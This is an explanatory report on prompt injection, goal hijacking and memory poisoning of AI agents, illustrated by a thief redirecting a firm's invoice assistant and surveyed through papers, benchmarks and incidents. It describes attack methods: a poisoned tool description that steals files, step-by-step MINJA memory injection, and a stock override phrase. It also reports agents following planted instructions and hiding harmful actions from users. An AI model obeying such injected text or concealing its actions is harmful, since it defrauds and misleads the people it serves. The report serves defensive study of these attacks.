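Someone investigating the theft might start by looking for modified files. They could compare each file's checksum, a short value computed from its contents, with an earlier one, and a mismatch would show that the file had changed. In version B, the checksums for the weights, program, system prompt and register would all match. The only difference is one extra email in the mailbox, where new emails are expected. The firm can't just stop emails from affecting drafts, because when a supplier sends a corrected invoice, the firm wants the new amount in the draft.

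### The confused deputy

The thief in version B has no access to the payment system but can use the assistant's. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its privileges gets it to use them on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

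Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to that directory. The company kept its billing records there too. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to the directory, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

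Hardy argues that the code for writing debugging output was correct when the engineers wrote it and became wrong only when they added the licence. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the customer and the licence. It was supposed to use the customer's authority to write debugging output and the licence's to write statistics, but it had "no way of expressing these intents". Checking for the name of the billing file would not have been enough, since the directory contained other sensitive files. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose which authority they were using, but some applications soon needed more than two.

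Hardy's preferred remedy was a capability, a single object that both identifies a file and authorises a program to write to it. A customer who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer without access to the billing file has no capability for that file, and so cannot pass one to the compiler.

The invoice assistant gets its authority from the firm but takes many of its details from emails. The thief's account number works like the name of the billing file. In both cases, an outsider chooses the target and the program acts on it with privileges the outsider lacks. Part of Hardy's remedy applies here too. If the payment tool accepted only a supplier from the register and filled in the account number itself, the assistant could not enter the thief's number. But the model would still choose which suppliers to pay and how much, and hostile text could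 influence those choices. The engineers at Tymshare could find the code that opened the file, but no line of code in the assistant decides whose instructions to follow.

Siu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases where an authenticated user gets an agent to do something the user lacks permission to do. Their example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. Hardy's customer fits that description, but the thief who emails the firm does not, because the thief isn't a user of the assistant.

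### Is prompt injection like SQL injection?

Programs use the language SQL to give commands to databases. A careless website might build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. If the visitor typed SQL, the database would run it as part of the command, and the visitor could read or change the data. This is called SQL injection, and Vassilev and colleagues describe it as "a similar flaw" to the one behind many attacks on language models. In both cases, data and instructions arrive through the same channel, so an attacker can put instructions where the system expects data.

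David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. He has noticed that security professionals who know web applications often assume the attacks are alike, and he worries that they will expect the same kind of fix. Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection because the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets that text as a command. A language model has no such division to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far.

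David C's objection is compatible with NIST's comparison, which explains well why the thief's email works but is misleading as a guide to fixing the problem, at least for the models in use today. He prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can reduce how often attacks succeed and how much harm they do, but he thinks they should not count on eliminating them, and that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

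He also thinks the history of SQL injection could repeat with language models. When SQL injection attacks peaked, around 2010, many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Safer defaults made the attacks rare only after a decade of leaks. Companies are now connecting language models to most kinds of application, but there is no equivalent of the parameterised query for them to adopt later.

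Even if someone invented one, an agent would still often have to act on what it reads, whereas a website never needs a visitor's name to act as a database command. A cook wants the assistant to follow the recipe, and the clerk wants it to act on a supplier's correction. A rule that outside text may never influence the agent's actions would make it useless for these tasks.

### Can models tell instructions from data?

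Raghavan and Schneier's essay *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025) mainly argues for making integrity the priority in AI security, but it also says that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs" because a model processes a sequence of tokens and has no mechanism for marking which of them carry authority. Developers can put delimiters around untrusted text or train a model to rank some instructions above others, but attackers can include delimiters too or claim the higher rank.

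Experiments show that models have an internal trace of the difference between a user's instruction and a stranger's, which weakens the argument. It is still unclear how much this trace controls what the models do.

*Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that injected tasks leave traces, and introduced a detector called TaskTracker. The paper defines task drift as a model's departure from the user's instructions because of instructions in outside text. Task drift is narrower than intent drift, which can have any cause. The definition is also stricter than Siu and colleagues' view of recipes, because it counts following any instruction in outside data as a malfunction, however harmless the instruction.

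TaskTracker reads the model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it processes text. It records them at the last token of the context, once after the model has read only the user's task and again after it has also read the outside text. Subtracting the first set from the second gives what the researchers call the activation delta:

Δ = Act(task and outside text) − Act(task alone)

They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the deltas of clean texts from those of texts with a planted instruction. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. On six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the classifiers reached 0.99 or more, even though the test included kinds of attack absent from the training data.

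In one check, the clean and poisoned texts contained the same questions. The poisoned texts included an instruction to answer them, while the clean ones worked them into the prose ("you may be wondering..."). On a model with 3.8 billion parameters, the classifier could barely distinguish the two using activations from early layers, scoring 0.58 to 0.62, but it scored 0.99 or higher with later layers. It was therefore detecting more than a change of topic. Abdelnabi and colleagues still weren't sure whether the activations captured the meaning of the instruction or something about its form and position. They tried only two attacks designed to evade the classifier, and neither worked.

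They also found that the signal was about as strong when the model ignored the planted instruction as when it carried it out. This helps a detector find planted instructions in both cases, but the signal doesn't show whether the model is about to follow one.

**Noticing and obeying.** Research on newer models has separated these two things. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted five ways of reading a model's internal state and tested them on two open models released in 2026. For each model they used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, and scored successful and failed attacks separately. Two of the five methods show the contrast most clearly:

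| What the method reads | Model | AUROC, failed attacks | AUROC, successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs that the prompt contains an injection (PIShield) | Qwen3.6 | 0.898 | 0.637 |
| | Gemma 4 | 0.980 | 0.821 |
| Attention moving away from the user's task (Attention Tracker) | Qwen3.6 | 0.691 | 0.949 |
| | Gemma 4 | 0.636 | 0.887 |

PIShield learns to recognise prompts that contain an injection, and does so best when the attack fails. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention has shifted from the trusted instruction, and best detects attacks that succeed. This difference may be because a model is more likely to resist an attack that it registers more strongly. But the successful attacks may also have been worded differently from the failed ones, so the table doesn't establish a cause.

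A model can also recognise an attack and act on it anyway. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 steps in which a small Qwen model encountered an injection and a probe detected it. In 47% of those steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to defend against it. High detection scores also call for caution. In another case Gupta and Tembey review, the length, position or surface appearance of the planted text could explain a probe's good results.

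*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye et al., 2026) offers an explanation of why the internal trace is unreliable. Programs mark each part of the context with tags that show its role, such as user text or a tool's result. In training, tags and style go together, because text with a user tag usually sounds like a user. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues put identical passages of ordinary web text inside different tags and trained probes to detect the tag alone. When they applied the probes to text whose style didn't match its tag, the probes' readings depended more on style than on the tag. The model therefore represents text in a tool's result that is written like a user's request much as it represents a real user's request.

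According to Gupta and Tembey's summary, injections succeeded 2% of the time when the planted text had the lowest probe scores for resembling a user's text, and 70% of the time when it had the highest. A model therefore represents who is speaking, but it infers this partly from how the text is written, which the attacker controls.

**Marking tokens by source.** It would be safer for the program to mark which tokens are instructions and which are data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) builds this into the model by changing the vectors it starts from. Instructions keep their usual vectors. For data, the program splits each vector into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so that (*x*, *y*) becomes (−*y*, *x*). The word "pay" then enters the model as a different vector when it comes from an email than when the clerk writes it. The email's sender can't change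 this by adding delimiters or claiming authority, because the program chooses which vectors to rotate according to where the text came from.

The researchers fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters with this change, on ordinary examples that contained no attacks. For comparison, they also trained standard versions that had only boundary markers and a prompt explaining which part was data. They then added an unrelated request to either the instruction or the data, and scored each model on whether it carried out the request only when it was in the instruction. ASIDE raised this separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, with little change in how well most of the models did their tasks.

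A further test showed that the models were using the mark. Zverev and colleagues gave a planted instruction the vectors a genuine one would have, changing nothing else, and the model carried it out almost twice as often. Standard models also develop distinct representations of instructions and data, but only after several layers, while ASIDE makes them distinct from the start.

The protection was far from complete. On one set of indirect attacks, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On another it fell from 45% to 36%, but almost all of that improvement came from two of the six models, and one model did worse. All the tests used a single exchange in which instructions and data were identified in advance. Zverev and colleagues left longer interactions for later work, so the results don't show how ASIDE would perform in an agent that reads dozens of tool results. The attacks came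 from standard collections, and an attacker who studied ASIDE might do better.

Raghavan and Schneier are right that standard models have no reliable way to mark authority, but ASIDE shows that developers can add a mark that attackers can't forge. Nothing yet guarantees that the model will follow the mark. A parameterised query does provide that guarantee, because the database never interprets the visitor's text as a command. In ASIDE, the rotated tokens still pass through the same layers as the instructions and can affect the output.

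A model that never obeyed instructions in its data could still be misled by false data. The thief could write in a forged invoice that the timber merchant has changed banks, and the assistant might use the new account number just as it uses the amount due. Preventing this requires a rule about which source to trust for which fact, such as the finance manager's rule about the register.

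## How do attackers redirect an agent in the middle of a task?

To redirect an agent during a task, an attacker has to get something into its context before the agent finishes. The attacker can plant an instruction in the user's request, in material the agent reads, or in the description of one of its tools. The attacker can also supply a false fact, instead of an instruction, that leads the agent to the result the attacker wants.

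*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced a list of ten security risks for agents, with "agent goal hijack" as the first entry. OWASP is a non-profit organisation, and many security teams use its lists of common software flaws. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes goal hijack as what happens "when an agent gets steered toward someone else's objectives". The attacker does this by manipulating the natural-language text the agent reads.

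The list has separate entries for tool misuse and for poisoned memory, and the entries overlap. The thief's email to the furniture maker, for example, gives the assistant a new objective and also makes it misuse a legitimate payment tool. It is therefore more informative to ask who wrote the hostile text, where the agent read it and which step changed as a result:

| Route | Who writes the text | Where the agent reads it | What changes |
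|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | A hostile user, or a stranger whose text the user pastes in | The user's request | The task itself |
| Indirect injection | Anyone who can send an email, share a document or edit a web page | The result of a search or file read | The actions that follow |
| Poisoned tool description | The maker of an outside tool, or someone who has tampered with it | The list of tools at the start of the task | The use of any tool |
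| False data | Anyone whose facts the agent relies on | An ordinary-looking document or record | A detail of an otherwise normal action |

### How each route works

In **direct injection**, the hostile text is part of the user's request. Kim and colleagues use the term both for attacks by users themselves and for attacks by outsiders who get their text into an otherwise harmless request. The accounts clerk might find a template online for month-end payments and paste it in without noticing a line that adds a payee. The assistant would then plan an extra payment from the start. ASIDE's method of marking text by its source wouldn't help, because the program would mark the whole template as the clerk's instructions.

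**Indirect injection.** The attacker leaves an instruction where the agent will come across it, and doesn't have to be there when it does. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give an example that runs as follows:

1. An attacker sends the user a fake marketing email containing an instruction.
2. The user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails.
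3. The assistant's email tool returns the attacker's message along with the others.
4. The assistant follows the instruction and marks an email about a contract deadline as read.
5. It gives the user a normal-looking summary that leaves the deadline out.

Attackers can plant instructions in almost anything an agent reads. For agents that work by looking at a screen, Dziemian and colleagues put them in sidebars and adverts. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a test for agents that type commands into a computer, also puts them in file names, settings files, archives and program output.

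Attackers can redirect an agent with **poisoned tool descriptions**, which contain instructions for the model. Many agents use tools made by other companies, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The tool's maker also writes its description, which the program adds to the model's context. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack with a calculator that added two numbers. Its description contained instructions to read private files on the user's computer and include their contents as an extra input to the calculator. When the user asked for a sum, the agent sent the files to the calculator's owner.

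The poisoned tool doesn't have to run to redirect the agent. If the furniture maker added a currency converter to its assistant, the converter's description could include a false rule about which account to use for large payments. The model reads all the tool descriptions together, so the rule could change how it uses the payment tool even when every invoice is in pounds and the converter isn't needed. The rule would be in the context for every task until someone removed the converter or corrected its description.

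**False data.** An attacker who knows how an agent does its job can supply false information that makes the normal procedure produce the wrong result. For example, a thief can send a forged invoice to an assistant that drafts payments. The assistant's objective stays the same, so strictly speaking the thief has not redirected it, but the thief gets the same draft payment as from a successful injection.

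### Why attacks that fit the task are hard to spot

The thief who wants the timber merchant's £4,180 could write to the firm in several ways:

- **As a command.** The email tells the assistant to disregard the finance manager's rules and pay a certain account.
- **As a request.** The email says that the merchant has changed banks and asks the firm to use the new account for this invoice.
- **As a fact.** The email contains only a copy of the invoice, with the thief's account number printed where the merchant's should be.

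All three could lead to the same draft. The command is the easiest to recognise, because real suppliers don't write like that. The request is harder, because honest suppliers also ask the firm to correct an amount or use a new address. If the firm receives twenty honest requests and one forged request a month, a filter that blocks every such request stops twenty useful messages for every attack.

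The altered invoice contains no instruction for a filter to find. It may match a genuine invoice word for word except for the account number, and the digits don't show whose account it is. The only way to detect the change would be to check the number against the register or call the merchant.

Dziemian and colleagues used harmful actions related to the agent's current work, such as adding a security hole while fixing a bug. They did not vary how closely the action fitted the task, so their results don't show how much a close fit helps the attacker. Nguyen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. In their records of GPT-5's runs, the model often seemed to mistake planted instructions for necessary steps in the job and carry them out alongside the real work. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the runs that contained an attack, so a user who checked only whether the job was done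 would usually have found nothing wrong.

### The first tests of hijacking

AgentDojo, a test that researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, simulates four settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent comes across data containing an attack designed to make it do a second, malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

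In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which reports AgentDojo results for an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the workspace tasks, and tested them on other workspace tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the testers hadn't used to develop them.

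The model was the same in both tests, so the 11% result mostly reflected its resistance to known attacks. Later tests have increasingly used adaptive attacks, which designers tailor to the system being tested.

CAISI also warned against relying on averages. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five of its malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. An agent that always falls for the ransom attack and occasionally sends the harmless email may be more dangerous than one with the opposite weaknesses, even if attacks on it succeed less often on average.

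### Large-scale tests

Public competitions give a better idea of what persistent attackers can do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Indirect injection breached confidentiality at an average rate of 29.8%, compared with 7.8% for direct injection, though part of this gap may come from differences between the scenarios.

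Two studies from 2026 concentrate on indirect injection. Dziemian and colleagues report a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes, while Nguyen and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks:

| | Competition | Fixed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Source of attacks | 464 participants | 56 prepared attacks |
| Models | 13 | 19 |
| Settings | 41 scenarios with tools, code or a screen | 40 command-line tasks |
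| Attempts | About 272,000 | 26,220 without added defences |
| What usually counts as success | The agent takes the harmful action and hides it from the user | A language model judges that the planted text influenced the agent's actions |
| Lowest rate | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 3.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Highest rate | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 41.9% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview) |

The competition was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants could see the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks confined to a single turn. But requiring participants to hide the attack lowered the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also passed the test for concealment. For Opus 4.5, about a quarter passed,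 which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts.

Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, were also the most likely to work on other models. When 44 of these attacks were rerun on the other models, they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, based on telling the model that it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker may therefore be able to develop an attack on one model and use it on an agent whose model they don't know.

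Nguyen and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 19.6%. The rate for Sonnet 4.6 was 3.2% because a spending limit cut its runs short, and they warn against reading this as resistance. Newer or larger models did not always resist attacks better. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5 Nano.

The program around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in a simple test program, and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. The commercial programs probably account for some of this drop, but not necessarily all of it, because the researchers had run each combination once and kept the successes. Some of those would have failed on a second run even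 in the original program.

Almost all these results are for agents working alone. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and found much less testing of attacks on complex groups of agents, or attacks that unfold over a long time.

### One attempt and many attempts

Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts in the competition, but participants successfully attacked it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. A persistent attacker can therefore have a high chance of eventually succeeding even when the success rate per attempt is low.

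If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

*P*(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Independence means that a failed attempt tells us nothing about whether the next one will work. Test results for Opus 4.5 from a separate Gray Swan benchmark, which appear in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, make it possible to check this assumption. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, so *p* = 0.047:

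| Attempts | Calculated, if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula is fairly close for ten attempts but far too high for a hundred. This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks never work in 37% of situations and work 7.5% of the time in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is still 4.7%, but the chance of success is 34% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred, very close to the measured results. Other mixtures could fit these three numbers just as well, but in any of them, repeated failures would suggest that the target is hard to attack.

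CAISI's older results show the same pattern. The average attack success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, 25 failures in a row would have been practically impossible.

An attacker who sees why one email failed can write a better one, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. In the competition, successes against several models jumped after participants apparently found a method that worked and reused it.

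The number that matters to the furniture maker depends on how the thief operates. A thief who emails the firm every day gets many attempts at one target, unless someone notices the failures and blocks the sender. If the thief instead sends one email to each of 10,000 firms and 0.2% of those attempts work, the expected number of successes is about 20, whether or not the attempts are independent.

### Models released in 2026

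Anthropic reports success rates for different numbers of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document describing the tests it ran before the model's release in July, also includes results for competing models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these rates from an indirect injection benchmark:

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
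|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

For a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. In a separate test on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, adaptive attacks had a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to a summary of Anthropic's system card by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026).

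The gap between Anthropic's models and its competitors' is large, but Anthropic made the comparison itself. The choice of attacks can also affect the ranking. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Gray Swan tests models with Shade, an automated attacker. Gray Swan collected 85 records of agents doing coding or personal tasks. Shade inserts an injection at a point a real attacker could reach, and the model under test continues from there. The report advises caution in comparing models because Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models. Shade may have learned weaknesses specific to Claude, or unusually strong attacks that work even better on other models.

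OpenAI and Google have published less comparable data. Early in 2026, VentureBeat reviewed three developers' disclosures and found that only one published injection success rates by number of attempts. Independent tests of Google's models have had mixed results. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their competition, 16% of them worked on Gemini 3 Pro and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview had the worst result in Nguyen and colleagues' study. Neither study covers Gemini 4.

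*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports much higher success rates for indirect injection against OpenAI's newer models, in tests of coding agents that control robots. The attacks succeeded between 81.8% and 90.9% of the time in all five configurations tested: GPT-6 Astra at three levels of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. The agents followed instructions planted in emails, suppliers' updates and the output of the robots' software, even when these instructions conflicted with the scene in front of the robot. No agent refused a task or asked for confirmation.

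These rates show that a recent model can still be easy to redirect in a setting its developer may not have had in mind. The test was probably small, though. The lowest and highest rates exactly match 9 and 10 successes out of 11, so one more failure could move a result by nine percentage points. The tasks, attacks and surrounding software also all differed from those in the test where GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20%, so the results don't show that GPT-6 models are more vulnerable.

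### Attacks outside the laboratory

Most published attacks on agents are demonstrations by researchers, but lists of "incidents" often mix these with real attacks. For example, OWASP's list uses EchoLeak to illustrate goal hijack. Researchers discovered EchoLeak in Microsoft's Copilot, and Microsoft said it had affected no customers. Sotiropoulos and colleagues nevertheless describe the list's examples as "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters".

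Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams demonstrated different attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. A team from the company Manifold Security showed that any other extension in a user's browser could take control of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Claude for Chrome waited for a click before starting one of nine built-in tasks, but never checked that the click came from a person. A hostile extension could forge the click and make the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. This resembles direct injection, because the order seems to come from the user, but the developer could fix it with ordinary code that checks the click. Another of the July attacks poisoned an agent's memory.

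There is also evidence that people are trying to attack agents in earnest. In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint described ten injections it had found on live web pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that some were fairly harmless. One contained a false claim that the copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page, and another asked them to recommend a particular consultant. Others were meant to make an agent delete files, reveal a secret key or send $5,000 through PayPal.

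Forcepoint thought the PayPal injection was meant for immediate use, because it included the exact amount, the link and the steps. Infosecurity Magazine names no victims of any of the ten injections. Many of them used stock phrases that tell a model to ignore its instructions, which makes them easy to find. An injection that reads like an ordinary supplier's letter would be much harder to find, so these ten may not be typical.

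In July 2025, Amazon released an official version of its coding assistant into which someone had inserted an instruction to delete users' files and cloud data. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* reports that the assistant had been installed more than 950,000 times, but Amazon said that the attack had affected no customer resources. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are now developing tools for indirect injection.

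Anthropic's threat report describes one attack with an actual victim, in which someone stole access keys from an AI company. Such cases may be rare because few attacks succeed, or because few victims discover the cause. If the furniture maker paid the thief, it would eventually hear from the timber merchant about the missing £4,180. To find the cause, it would then have to connect the wrong account number in the payment system with one email among the hundreds its assistant had read.

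## How can a change of intent outlast the task?

A prompt injection usually stops working when the task ends, because the program discards the context and builds a new one for the next task. An attacker who wants a longer effect has to change something that shapes later tasks: the agent's memory, a file the agent loads, or the model's weights.

If the invoice assistant reads the thief's email and makes one wrong draft, the furniture maker may lose £4,180. If the assistant also saves a note that the timber merchant has changed banks, later payments meant for the merchant may also go to the thief, even after the clerk deletes the email.

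| Place of the change | What the attacker needs | How long it lasts | Would a file checksum reveal it? | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's memory | A way to get text in front of the agent | Until someone deletes it or other entries crowd it out | No, because memory changes all the time anyway | Delete the entry and its copies, or restore a backup |
| Memory or messages that several agents share | Influence over one agent or user | As above, but one agent can poison another again | No, for the same reason | Clean all the agents together |
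| Instruction file or skill | A user who installs it, or permission to edit the file | Until someone removes the file | Only if the file was clean when the owner recorded the checksum | Delete the file and undo whatever it changed |
| Weights, through training data | A way to get documents into the training data | Possibly the life of the model | No, because the first checksum already describes the poisoned weights | Retrain without the documents; further clean training may help |
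| Weights, through direct access | Control of the training process or the stored weights | Possibly the life of the model | Only if the attacker replaced the weights after the developer recorded the checksum | Go back to trusted weights, if any exist |

### Poisoned memory

When a new task starts, the program typically searches the agent's memory and adds the closest matches to the context. A poisoned note does harm only if the program saves it and later retrieves it, and the model then acts on it. The chance of a complete attack is therefore a product:

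*P*(success) = *P*(saved) × *P*(retrieved, if saved) × *P*(acted on, if retrieved)

Early research concentrated on retrieval. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, assumed that the attacker could add records directly to the agent's memory. To search memory by meaning, many agents turn each record and request into a list of numbers, then retrieve the records whose numbers are closest to the request's. The researchers looked for a short trigger phrase that gave all requests containing it similar numbers, far from those of other requests and records, and put the same phrase in the planted records. Requests with the trigger then retrieved the planted records, while other requests were largely unaffected.

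The agents in these tests retrieved poisoned records 82% of the time, and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time, although fewer than one record in a thousand was poisoned. But the attacker needed permission to write to the memory, and the trigger had to appear in the user's request.

An attack called MINJA does without both. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, studied agents whose users share one memory, such as a hospital assistant that saves past requests, together with its own reasoning, as examples for later. The attacker is an ordinary user:

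1. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a false explanation of why the answer is in patient B's file.
2. The assistant repeats the explanation in its reasoning, and the program saves the exchange.
3. The attacker asks similar questions with less and less of the explanation. The assistant fills in the rest from its saved examples.
4. Eventually the memory holds an innocent question about patient A, followed by reasoning that leads to patient B.
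5. A doctor asks about patient A. The program retrieves the saved example, and the assistant looks up the wrong patient.

On average, the attacker got the false records into memory 98.2% of the time, and the attack succeeded 76.8% of the time.

Those rates may depend on the memory containing little else. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a health records agent that used GPT-4o-mini. It succeeded 62% of the time when the memory started empty, but only 6.67% when the memory already held six genuine entries, two of them about the targeted patient. The agent retrieved at most three entries for each request, so genuine entries could displace poisoned ones. The test used only one pair of patients and 50 versions of the attack, and GPT-4o-mini is an old model.

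### Memory attacks on newer models

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, gave the attacker less access still. The attacker can only alter a document or web page that the user shows to the assistant, and tries to make the assistant save a false "fact" about the user. The researchers measured the three stages separately. These are the results for memories meant to change an agent's actions, in a set-up where a separate model manages the memory and the later task is related to the false fact:

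| Model | Saved | Retrieved, if saved | Acted on, if retrieved | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% | 94% | 60% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.5% | 96% | 79% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 95% | 89% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 82.5% | 95% | 80% | 63% |

The models differ mainly at the first stage. Sonnet 4.6 seldom saves the false fact to memory, but if the fact gets there some other way, the model acts on it in 60% of related tasks. When the later task was unrelated to the false fact, the complete attack worked at most 5% of the time on any model. This limit doesn't matter to a thief who wants the timber merchant's payments, because the note only has to come up when the assistant pays the merchant.

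The number of these false facts that get saved also depends on the design of the memory. When GPT-5.5 controlled its own memory through a tool, it saved 91.5% of them, nearly twice as many as with the separate manager. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. They had picked attacks that had already succeeded in the simulation, so the test shows that such attacks also work on real products, but not how often a new one would.

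Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) ran the longest tests, in *MemoryDojo*. They put an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna through sequences of tasks with five different memory systems, and planted an instruction once, in a tool result during the first task. In later tasks, the agent carried out the instruction at least once in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. After another model tuned the instruction's wording to each memory system, the range was 30% to 71%.

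In a harder version, the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, and the tasks alternated between four kinds of work. The agent carried out the instruction in 0% to 45% of runs, and in at most about 5% of individual tasks. This supports Sunil and colleagues' finding that a full memory gives some protection, although the weakest system was still affected in nearly half of its runs.

Saving an instruction doesn't guarantee that the agent will see it again. Graphiti saved the planted text in 98% of runs but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. In one run the researchers inspected, it had saved the text word for word, but its search returned short facts that left the instruction out. In four of the five systems, the effect faded over later tasks. The fifth, Letta, keeps some notes permanently in the context, and the agent was still following the instruction in about 15% of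 tasks more than 30 tasks later. But when Letta's memory already held the 50 conversations, the attack never worked.

Deleting the original note may not end the attack, because the agent can make copies. Suppose the invoice assistant follows its false note and drafts a payment to the thief. The program then saves a record of the session, including the thief's account number. Next month, this record looks like a precedent. In the tests with the tuned wording and a system called A-MEM, the agent retrieved at least one such copy in 63% of the tasks where it retrieved poisoned material, and retrieved only copies in 13% of them. To remove the attack, the firm would have to find every entry derived from the original note, or restore a backup from before the attack and lose the genuine notes made since.

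Companies already try to plant memories in AI assistants for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found 50 examples from 31 companies in links in email traffic over 60 days. Typically, a button on a web page offers to summarise the page with AI. Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request that also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses, and free tools exist for making such buttons. Microsoft counted attempts and gives no success rate. Most assistants let users view and delete saved memories, but a user has to suspect something before looking.

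### Spread from one agent to another

MINJA passes a change from one user's session to another's through shared memory. A change can also spread between separate agents if one reads what another writes. If the furniture maker added an agent for ordering timber, and that agent read the invoice assistant's notes, it could copy the thief's account number into its own memory. Cleaning the assistant's memory would then leave the copy in the ordering agent's memory, and the number could return to the assistant in the next message about the merchant.

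*MemPoison* (2026) measures one step in this process. In tests of ten agents, poisoned memory moved the answer towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. Entries from another agent or a tool had this effect more often than entries from the user. Agents therefore seem too ready to accept entries from each other, but the tests measured how easily one agent picks up a poisoned entry, not how far the entry spreads through a group.

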